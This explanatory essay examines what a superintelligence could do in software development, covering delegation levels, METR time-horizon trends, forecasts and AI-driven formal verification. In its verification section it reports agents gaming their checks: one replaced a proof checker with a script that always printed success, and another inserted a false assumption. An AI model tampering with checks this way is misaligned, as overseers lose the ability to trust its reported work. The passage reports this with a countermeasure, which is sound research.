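# What an artificial superintelligence could do in software development, and the risks of handing development over to it

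## What superintelligence and software development mean

An artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical computer system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work, including programming. Nobody has built one, so researchers can only study indirectly what it could do with software and what might go wrong if people let it change the programs that banks, hospitals and power grids run on. The answers depend a good deal on what "superintelligence" and "software development" mean.

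### Definitions of superintelligence

The idea goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) describes a machine that can far surpass even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, a process now called recursive self-improvement. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

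The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its usual meaning in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014): an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". His 1997 definition, reproduced in a wiki entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala, explicitly includes "general wisdom and social skills". Both matter in software development because much of the work is finding out what people want.

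Definitions of superintelligence differ in how capable a system must be. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has organised a petition to halt the development of superintelligence, uses a definition close to Bostrom's. According to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the system must be able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, set a lower threshold in their bill. It would count a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Since 29 September 2026, the term has also had an official American meaning that doesn't depend on how capable a system is. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* describes a presidential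 order that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for everything the law defines as artificial intelligence, including today's chatbots. Questions about superhuman programming concern only Bostrom's sense, which has no agreed technical threshold, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*.

### Bostrom's three forms, as programmers

Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence, which would make rather different programmers. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. According to a passage in *Superintelligence*, reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a simulated human brain running at 10,000 times natural speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

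To such a mind, the outside world, including the computer, would seem almost to stand still. At 10,000 times human speed, a 20-minute wait for a program's automatic tests would feel like about 139 days. If a change takes a human 40 hours, with 30 spent thinking and typing and 10 spent waiting for tests, colleagues and a customer's reply, the 30 hours would shrink to 11 seconds but the 10 hours would remain, so the whole job would go only four times as fast. A fast programmer would also try to reduce the waiting, for instance by writing quicker tests, but it could not make the customer answer sooner.

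A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. It works best on jobs that split into largely independent parts, such as translating 5,000 separate modules of an old program into a newer language. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that the members spend effort on communicating and that no single part of the job finishes as early as it would with one very fast mind. Ten people searching the internet for one fact find it only a little sooner than one person does, whereas one person working ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time. Digital minds would still have an advantage over human teams, because anyone who had trained one good digital programmer could copy it a thousand times.

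Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines the remaining form as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom compares the difference to the gap between humans and other animals. A programmer of this kind might keep track of how several million lines of code all affect each other, which no human does. In principle, quality reduces to speed, because a person with enough paper and patience can follow the steps of any computation. But those steps might take far longer than a lifetime, and Bostrom's definition is about what humans can do in practice.

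He also held that any of the forms could, over time, develop the technology for the others. Wilks (2019), in a Gresham College lecture, called this an odd conclusion, using vastly speeded-up intelligence as his example. His doubt has some force in software, because a programmer who misunderstands how two servers interact may still misunderstand it when thinking 10,000 times faster. But that programmer would also have the equivalent of 10,000 years to study in each calendar year, and humans have learned a great deal in less time than that.

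### The claim that it would make few errors

Popular accounts rarely go into any of this. In IBM's explainer on superintelligence, Mucci and Stryker (2023) write that such a system could write and debug programs, with its ability to "significantly reduce human errors, particularly in programming and risk management", but they don't explain how. They could mean that the system would make fewer mistakes than a human when it writes code, that it would find mistakes in human code, or that humans would no longer be writing code and so couldn't make any. They also list AI systems that generate code without human intervention among the technologies that must develop further before a superintelligence can exist, which makes automatic programming both a prerequisite for superintelligence and a benefit of it. Mucci and Stryker also warn that the system's behaviour could be unpredictable and uncontrollable,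 which is hard to reconcile with a low error rate unless "error" excludes some behaviour that people did not want.

### One change to a bank's payment program

The making of a small piece of software shows how many things "error" can mean. A bank's customers complain that payments sometimes leave their accounts twice: the phone hangs, they press the button again, and both orders go through. The *requirement*, a statement of what people want, is that nobody should pay twice by accident. The *specification* turns this into a statement of what the program must do: if an account sends two orders with the same payee and amount within 60 seconds, carry out the first, hold the second and ask the customer. (A specification is formal when a machine can check a program against it. This one is in English, so it is not.)

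The *design* divides up the work. For example, several servers handle payments, and each checks a shared table of recent orders before it pays. A programmer then writes the *code*, along with *tests* that run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. In *code review*, a colleague reads the change and approves it or sends it back. *Deployment* puts the change into production, the live system that customers use. All later work is *maintenance*, including patches, which repair faults and security flaws.

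A mistake can enter at every step.

| Step | A mistake that can enter | Who can catch it today |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Nobody mentions shop tills that resend an order after losing the connection | Support staff, customers |
| Specification | The rule also holds back someone who buys two identical coffees | An analyst or tester who thinks of odd cases |
| Design | Two servers look in the table at the same moment and neither sees the other's order | An experienced engineer |
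| Code | The programmer compares London time with universal time, and the 60-second window is an hour out all summer | Tests, the reviewer |
| Tests | The tests send orders one after another, never together | The reviewer, if anyone |
| Code review | The reviewer skims a long change late in the day | A second reviewer, or staff who watch the live system |
| Deployment | Half the servers run the old version for an hour | Operations engineers, who can restore the previous state |
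| Maintenance | A year later another team adds instant payments that bypass the check | Auditors, customers |

The design mistake appears when the customer's two taps reach servers A and B a millisecond apart. A checks the table and finds no record of the order. B finds none either, because A has not yet recorded it. Each server then processes the payment and records the order. Both have followed their instructions exactly, but the customer has paid twice. The fix is to make checking and recording one indivisible operation, so that B has to wait until A has finished. Human testers often miss such faults, which depend on timing. A better mind might spot this one at a glance.

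When someone pays for a coffee and 40 seconds later buys the same again for a friend, the program holds the second payment, as its specification requires. The system could not work out from coding skill alone whether the bank would rather annoy coffee drinkers or let a few double payments through. It would have to ask, or guess well from what it knew about banks and their customers. A superintelligence with the social skills in Bostrom's 1997 definition might do this far better than the bank's analysts, though that is conjecture. Making few errors therefore requires both code that matches its specification and a specification that matches what people want, and Mucci and Stryker do not separate the two.

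### Four degrees of delegation

AI systems already do parts of this work. A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits code, runs programs and acts on the results over many steps. The number of human checks in the table that remain depends on what the bank permits the agent to do.

1. **Suggesting code.** The agent proposes some lines, and a programmer accepts, alters or discards them. It needs no write access, that is, no permission to change code, data or settings.
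2. **Writing code that a person approves.** The agent produces the whole change, tests included, and a person reviews it before anyone merges it, which means adding it to the shared copy of the program. Google described this arrangement in April 2026, when it said that AI generated about three quarters of its new code and that engineers then reviewed it.
3. **Merging code without approval.** The change enters the shared copy before any human has read it. Other programmers may build on it, but customers feel nothing until someone deploys it.
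4. **Deploying to live systems.** The agent's change is moving real money within minutes. The first human to notice a mistake may be a customer.

The scale ranks how much an AI system is allowed to do, which is separate from how capable it is. A cautious bank could limit a superintelligence to making suggestions, while a careless one could let a mediocre agent deploy code. An agent's official permissions can also differ from what it is allowed to do in practice. A programmer who approves 3,000 lines without reading them has, in effect, let the agent merge unreviewed code. Since February 2025, programmers have used the term "vibe coding" for describing a task to an AI system and working from the results, often without thoroughly reviewing the code.

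### Critical software

Letting an agent deploy a photo filter risks some ugly photos. Payment systems, operating systems and air traffic control belong to critical software, software whose failure or misuse could cause serious harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew up a more technical definition in 2021, to carry out a presidential order on cybersecurity. The glossary entry for NIST's *critical software* lists five attributes, any one of which is enough:

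- the software runs with elevated privilege (rights that ordinary programs lack) or manages privileges;
- it has direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources;
- it controls access to data or to operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment;
- it performs a function critical to trust;
- it operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

Software also counts if it depends directly on a component with one of these attributes. The bank's payment program probably qualifies in several ways, but a built-in library that checks the customer's identity would be enough.

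NIST's list is based on what a program can access and what else an attacker could compromise by taking it over. That suits an order on cybersecurity, but it fits accidental malfunction less well, because a program with no special privileges can still miscalculate the wages of a million people. The broader wording covers such a program because its test is serious harm, but it leaves "serious" to judgement.

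### Evidence about a system that does not exist

Nobody can test a superintelligence, so any claim about its programming rests on something else: measurements of current systems, mathematical limits, or analogy.

Measurements show how a given system performed on given tasks. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. A series of these results can show a trend, but not whether it will continue beyond the level of the best humans. Strength in one field also doesn't guarantee strength in another. Outlook India, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that current systems solve advanced mathematics problems but still make basic errors in projects with many steps. Experts also interpret the same results differently. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, told CBS News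 in September 2026 that humans are "getting so close to being outsmarted", while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that today's systems are nowhere near humans' general capabilities.

*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took a single result, a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a sign that AI will probably outperform the best humans in nearly every field. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. A mathematician at Anthropic had announced the proof, which he found with the help of the company's model Claude, and other mathematicians were still examining it. Outlook India described a smaller result, an improvement of a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%, and treated the hypothesis as unsolved. Even a confirmed proof would leave a gap between mathematics and software development, because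 a conjecture has a fixed statement from the start and the bank's requirement does not. Wang himself said that "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" remain, and in software those three make up most of the table above.

Mathematical limits apply to any system, however intelligent. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will ever stop. A superintelligence running on a computer couldn't do it either, but it may still be able to prove things about a particular program. An ordinary programmer can show that the bank's duplicate check always stops, because it looks through a finite table once. Limits of this kind rule out a perfect detector of faults in arbitrary software, for example, but we can't use them to estimate how good a system will get at handling the programs people actually use.

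Much of the case for superhuman programming rests on analogy, the weakest of these supports. Bostrom's comparison with animals makes it plausible that minds above the human level are possible, but it doesn't show how such a mind would debug software. Analogies can also support opposite conclusions. If a collective superintelligence works like a human team, adding members should increase its output. Yet a commenter under *Superintelligence 5* claimed to have found that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The discussion doesn't include the tallies, so they deserve little weight, and neither explanation would settle whether a million copies of one programmer would have the same decline in output per member.

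Good expected computer components to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but inferred that an ultraintelligent machine would still need to do a vast number of things in parallel. The collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* also quotes him as saying it was "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

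## How far coding systems have come and what can be extrapolated

Good made that guess without a series of measurements, which forecasters now have. The series comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. Much of the argument about when AI systems will outdo human programmers is about how far to trust the series.

### How METR measures a time horizon

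*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI agents, and measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes people. The set has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each result. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task, because two is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4.

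An agent attempts each task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and rescore them. METR then fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the human time. A simple way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, whatever b is. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve passes through 0.8.

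Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, has the highest 50% horizon on METR's chart as updated in May, at 16 hours or more. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts its 80% horizon at about 4 hours. Horizons of 16 and 4 hours correspond to b = 1, so the curve predicts 80% success on 4-hour tasks, 50% on 16-hour tasks and 20% on 64-hour tasks.

The name "time horizon" misleads people because it refers to how long a task takes a human, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance of success on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the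 rest.

### The trend and its error bars

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists milestones from METR's chart of the length of tasks AI models can complete. GPT-4, released in March 2023, managed tasks of about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. From o1 to Opus 4.6, task length grew eighteenfold in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. That is about twice as fast as in METR's original data, where it doubled roughly every 7 months between 2019 and 2025.

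But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since o1 was nearly 5 months if the true value was 5 hours, and about 2 months if it was 66. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", and Lee concluded that the acceleration might be a statistical artifact.

The interval is wide because there are too few hard tasks. To place a model on the curve, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 was already solving some of the hardest. When METR enlarged its task set in January, it reported that it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the other 26 (METR, 2026). It also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as "nearly saturated", and by May the chart carried a warning that values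 above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded with a new set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The set adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take humans far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. On tasks where a program can check the answer, progress is still exponential. Secondhand reports put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, close to the pace since o1.

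Results were much weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America says the staff considered none of them useful. It also says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can clear METR's bar without being useful to METR, so the size of the improvement remains unclear. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

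A plausible cause of the gap is how companies train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. With code, a computer can run tests and sort successes from failures within minutes. Nobody can sort proposals for a new research direction that quickly. METR (2026) included both kinds of task when it tested Opus 5.5 before its release in September. One was a contest to train a small language model quickly, which can be judged by training time, and the other used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated.

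Most of software development, the bank's duplicate-payment check included, lies between those two.

### A compiler for $20,000

Agents have also completed projects much larger than anything METR timed. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can execute. The agents worked in parallel on a shared copy of the code, without internet access. They wrote about 100,000 lines in the language Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000 in computing charges. The result could compile Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers.

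Carlini didn't write the compiler, but he built the system that kept the agents running and improved the tests when they proved too weak to guide the agents. At one stage all 16 agents were stuck on the same fault in Linux and kept overwriting each other's repairs. He solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the files while each agent looked for faults in a different subset. He mostly contributed by turning one large problem into many that a machine could check.

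The compiler had serious defects. It relied on GCC to compile a small part of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own assembler and linker, the tools that finish the translation, were still faulty. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke working features, which suggests that the project was near the limit of what the model could manage.

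A C compiler is also an unusually favourable job for a coding system, because the language has a published standard, decades of test programs exist, and GCC can supply the right answer for any input. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. That job had a similar advantage, because the old program largely defines what the new one must do. Most new software has no such reference.

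METR might not count either project as one long task. It excludes work that people could easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Writing a compiler involves both kinds of work, so Carlini's result is good evidence that many agents with good tests can produce a large program cheaply, but weaker evidence about a single agent's time horizon.

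### From sixteen hours to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times METR's 16 hours, so the trend would need about seven more doublings to reach year-long tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 25 months from early 2026, giving an agent an even chance at such a task in the spring of 2028. At the older pace of 7 months, it would take 49 months, until the spring of 2030.

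The 16-hour figure is a lower bound for a model that others have since overtaken. Naam reproduces a newer estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd used Anthropic's index of its own models' general capability to estimate 30 to 40 hours for the best systems available, presumably at 50% success. Because he inferred this from other scores, it is weaker evidence than a direct measurement.

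| Starting value | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (early 2026, 50% success) | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |
| 35 hours (November 2026, Todd's estimate) | 5.8 | 21 months | 41 months |
| 4 hours (early 2026, 80% success) | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months |

Todd's higher starting value hardly changes the calendar date, because he made the estimate later in the year. The doubling time affects the date far more. Uncertainty as wide as the interval for Opus 4.6 would also shift the date by more than a year, even with the shorter doubling time.

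All these dates assume that the exponential continues. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. It rejects a logistic curve, which would level off, because it has seen no slowing. But it also explains that the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, and that tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. We therefore can't tell from the measurements whether progress will level off, and extrapolating from them is conjecture.

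### Why a year-long horizon would fall short of superintelligence

If an agent does reach 2,000 hours at 50% and the curve keeps the shape it had for Mythos Preview, the agent would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a human 500 hours, or about three months. Its 99% horizon would be only 20 hours. (METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones would distort the result.) A bank that made 3,000 changes in a year, each of which would take a human 20 hours, could expect about 30 to fail, which might be more than it tolerates from its human staff.

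Repeated attempts help less than they would if their outcomes were independent. Seven independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 99% of the time. But on a third of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 failed every attempt. Even when one attempt succeeds, a person or program must recognise it among the failures, which is easy when the task is to write a compiler but hard when it is to design a payment system.

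The human in the comparison is also an ordinary professional new to the job, which METR suggests thinking of as a new hire or a freelance contractor with little knowledge of the project. That is well below Bostrom's standard, which also covers nearly every field. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a system could have a time horizon of a year in programming but only an hour in another field.

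Large software projects also take many people many years. A hundred programmers working for five years put in a million hours, nine doublings beyond a working year. If an agent's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, going from a year to a million hours would take another 32 months. A company with thousands of copies of a year-horizon agent might not need to wait that long, since the copies could divide the work as Carlini's did. Such agents might completely change the software industry without being superintelligent.

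### Benchmarks against work inside AI companies

Naam objects that the benchmark already exaggerates what agents can do. In 2026 OpenAI and Google published how often agents succeed at tasks given to them by the companies' own staff. By his reading, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The task lengths estimated from benchmark scores are 41 times longer for Google's agents and 33 times longer for OpenAI's.

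Part of this gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times people who have never seen the project, and an expert who knows it can be up to ten times faster, so the same work may count as ten hours on METR's scale and one hour on OpenAI's. If that accounts for the full factor of ten, a factor of three or four remains, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain.

METR concedes much of this. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole work instead of running automatic tests. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. None involve other agents, few require conserving a limited resource, and very few punish a mistake. He concludes that the benchmark tells us "almost nothing" about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because a contrived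 test can still track real improvement, and Carlini's compiler would have been out of reach for the models that scored 4 minutes in 2023. Witkin's case against reading the hours on the chart literally is stronger.

The choice of 80% also makes the gap look larger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the following estimated success rates.

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
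|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the two October figures, with each band placed at its midpoint, crosses 50% at about 2 hours and 13 minutes. The same calculation for March gives about 51 minutes. By this rough estimate, the 50% horizon inside OpenAI doubled about every 5 months, which is slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its original one.

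At 80% the curve gives 16 minutes for October, the same as Naam's figure, and 13 minutes for March, so there was hardly any growth. This fits his claim that the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But the October figure is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the calculation would give 24 minutes. Impossible requests also lower the measured horizon more at this level. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam tried to correct for such requests, and says that the remaining uncertainty has little effect on his conclusions.

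The time horizon on real work is much shorter than on the benchmark, and how fast it is growing depends on the success rate one needs. A 50% success rate may be enough for someone who can check the result and try again, but a bank that lets agents deploy to live systems needs at least 80%, and in practice much more.

Averages also hide large differences between tasks. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run (the long computation that produces a model), but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of general capability.

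### Forecasts for an automated coder

An automated coder, a system that could replace all the human programmers at an AI company without slowing its work, would need to be highly reliable on the kind of tasks in OpenAI's figures. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, nonetheless thinks one could arrive very soon. Its November forecasts, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, are for a stronger system, a superhuman AI researcher that could take over all AI research. All the project's forecasters think this system will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Eli Lifland's earlier median was about 2030. An automated coder should arrive no later than the researcher, since AI research includes programming.

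A 2027 date is earlier than the simple extrapolation suggests, because even at the 3.6-month pace, the horizon would not reach a year until 2028. The forecasters must therefore expect progress to speed up further, or think that a shorter horizon is enough. Their largest single piece of evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it used to. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

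Thezvi expects somewhat slower progress. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks that some people are overreacting to the METR assessment, and that much of the shift is a late response to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

Naam gives reasons for expecting a longer wait. He finds an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach one working year in the second half of 2030, nearly four years from now. If it doubled every 7 months, it would get there in 2034. He thinks the 80% horizon has recently grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend. An automated coder might not need a year-long horizon, since programmers divide their work into smaller pieces. But if no human programmers remained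 to fix its mistakes, it would need to succeed far more than 80% of the time.

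## Writing new programs with proofs that they are correct

A bank that cannot accept one failed change in a hundred might want proof that each change is correct, rather than a high success rate. Formal verification means producing a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its formal specification. Such a proof covers every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs somebody chose to try. The most ambitious hope for superintelligent programming is that a superintelligence would supply a proof of correctness with every program it writes.

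Writing programs with proofs would get round a weakness of today's agents. Repeated attempts help only if someone can pick out the successes, and a proof checker does that automatically. Even if an agent failed nine times out of ten, the checker would reject the failures, so the agent could still deliver only correct programs. Users wouldn't have to trust the agent, however clever it was. But "correct" here means only that the program matches a formal statement of what it should do, and somebody has to get that statement right first.

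### From an intention to a checked proof

The work has five steps, which a program for sorting numbers can illustrate.

| Step | Takes in | Gives out | For a sorting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | A user's need | A description in ordinary language | "Put these numbers in order" |
| Formal specification | The description | Exact conditions on inputs and outputs | The output is in ascending order and has the same items as the input |
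| Search for a program | The specification | Code that may or may not meet it | Halve the list, sort each half, merge the halves |
| Search for a proof | The specification and the code | A chain of logical steps from one to the other | Merging two sorted lists gives a sorted list, and so on |
| Checking | The specification, the code and the proof | Acceptance or rejection | Accepted |

The two searches often happen together, because changing the program can make the proof easier. Much of the proof search consists of finding an invariant, a statement that remains true however long the program runs. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from etcd, a database that runs on several servers. The servers elect a leader, and each election begins a numbered term. The proof must show that no two servers ever lead in the same term.

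Checking that each step of the system preserves this property would not be enough, because a state with one leader could still contain stray votes that produce a second leader one step later. The AI agent that proved the property used a stronger invariant: every leader has votes from a majority, and no server votes for two candidates in one term. It proved that the invariant holds at the start, when nobody has voted, that every possible step preserves it, and that it implies the original property. Two leaders in the same term would each need votes from a majority, and any two majorities share at least one server. With five servers, for example, a majority is three. The shared server would have had to vote for both leaders, which the invariant rules out.

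Finding such an invariant takes ingenuity, but checking the finished proof is routine. Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) use a small program called the kernel to check every logical step (Yao 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*). The kernel checks a proof the same way however it was found. In *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which their agent made 59 attempts at individual steps, 48 of which failed, and still completed a valid proof in under three minutes.

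The kernel protects users only if the agent can't tamper with it. In the runs that Cheng and colleagues observed, one agent replaced the proof checker with a script that always printed a success message. Another added a false assumption, from which it could prove anything. Both are cases of reward hacking. The researchers therefore check each finished proof on a fresh copy of the system, with the original specification and tools.

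### The cost to human experts

People have verified large programs this way, but it took great effort. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system's kernel, or core (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Tu and colleagues estimate that verifying it took 22 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts about 25 person-years for the whole project, including design and programming, and reports 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 lines of C code. At 2,000 hours a year, 22 person-years is almost six hours for each verified line of code.

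The other standard example is CompCert, a compiler for most of C. Its proofs took 6 person-years and 100,000 lines of Rocq, eight times the length of the compiler. Because of these proofs, any safety property proved about a C program also holds for the machine code that CompCert produces from it, as Leroy points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*. Carlini's agents wrote their C compiler in two weeks, but it came with no such guarantee and had known faults.

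These costs overstate what a second project would need, since the seL4 team also had to do new research and build new tools. Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *CSLib*, describe a drone running seL4 that withstood six weeks of attacks by an expert team in a US defence research programme. But they think most commercial projects could not justify the expense of such proofs. If AI agents could do the proving, the expense would matter much less.

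### What AI agents can prove

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested how well language models could do the two searches. They assembled 12,504 formal specifications in three languages, most of them for a single function, and used those that passed quality checks. A model had to return both code and proof for each specification. It usually had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to fill in many proof steps, while in Lean the model must supply more of the proof itself.

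Eight months later, Yao gave GPT-5.4 a tool for searching Lean's mathematical library and up to 50 calls to the model per task. It solved 95.0% of 423 Lean specifications from the same benchmark. The tasks and the number of attempts differ from those behind the 27%, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough measure of progress. Still, they suggest that proving single functions correct will soon be too easy a test to distinguish the best models.

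Whole programs are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 43 projects built from real software, each made of several modules, with 2,705 specifications in all. Each agent had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met every specification. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 came second, completing 8. There were ten projects that no agent completed, even in a second test in which the researchers supplied the code.

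The researchers count only complete projects because a program with even one unproved specification could still have the fault that the proof would have ruled out. An average project has 63 specifications. If GPT-5.5 had missed 13% of them at random, it would have completed hardly any projects of that size. Its failures instead came in clusters, where several specifications depended on the same few invariants, which the agent never found. More attempts of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the agent needed a better idea. A superintelligence should by definition be better at coming up with such ideas.

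Vero mostly leaves out systems in which many things happen at once, like the bank's two payment servers. Cheng and colleagues test proofs about such systems, but the proofs cover the design, not the code. GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 of 70 properties of real designs, or 44%. In separate work with the same tools, agents proved the intended properties of seven designs that had no earlier proof, including logs that databases use to recover after a crash. Attempting such a proof would have exposed the timing flaw in the bank's duplicate check, but it wouldn't have caught mistakes a programmer made when implementing a sound design.

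Some of the remaining difficulty may come from a lack of training examples. Tu and colleagues' agent proved 48.0% of a set of mathematical statements but only 30.9% of statements taken from programs, which involve many more conditions. Poesia, Henniger and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Disco*, point out that the largest public collection of Dafny programs had fewer than 800 files, compared with millions of projects in Python. They had AI models write more than 100,000 verified programs in Dafny and two other languages. Training on these programs made an open model much better at verification, in some cases about as good as Claude 4.5 Opus.

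Verification by agents is also fairly cheap. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) reports a trial on five components written in Rust. Asking an agent to specify and verify its code as well as write it raised the cost of all five, to less than 1.4 times the original for three components and at most 2.9 times for the other two. The trial used one model and three runs per condition, and the components were small compared with seL4.

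A proof checker tests every attempt quickly and automatically, which provides the feedback reinforcement learning needs, so success rates will probably keep rising. It is conjecture that a superintelligence could redo the seL4 proof in an afternoon, but nothing known rules it out. Deciding what it should prove is harder than producing the proof.

### Proofs of incomplete specifications

Suppose someone specifies a sorting program with a single condition, that the output is in ascending order:

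for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this condition, because an empty list has no two items that could be out of order. A checker would correctly accept the proof. Adding a second condition, that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times, rules this program out. Barrett and colleagues, who are building a library of verified computer science in Lean, put both conditions into one theorem about merge sort, the method of halving and merging in the table above.

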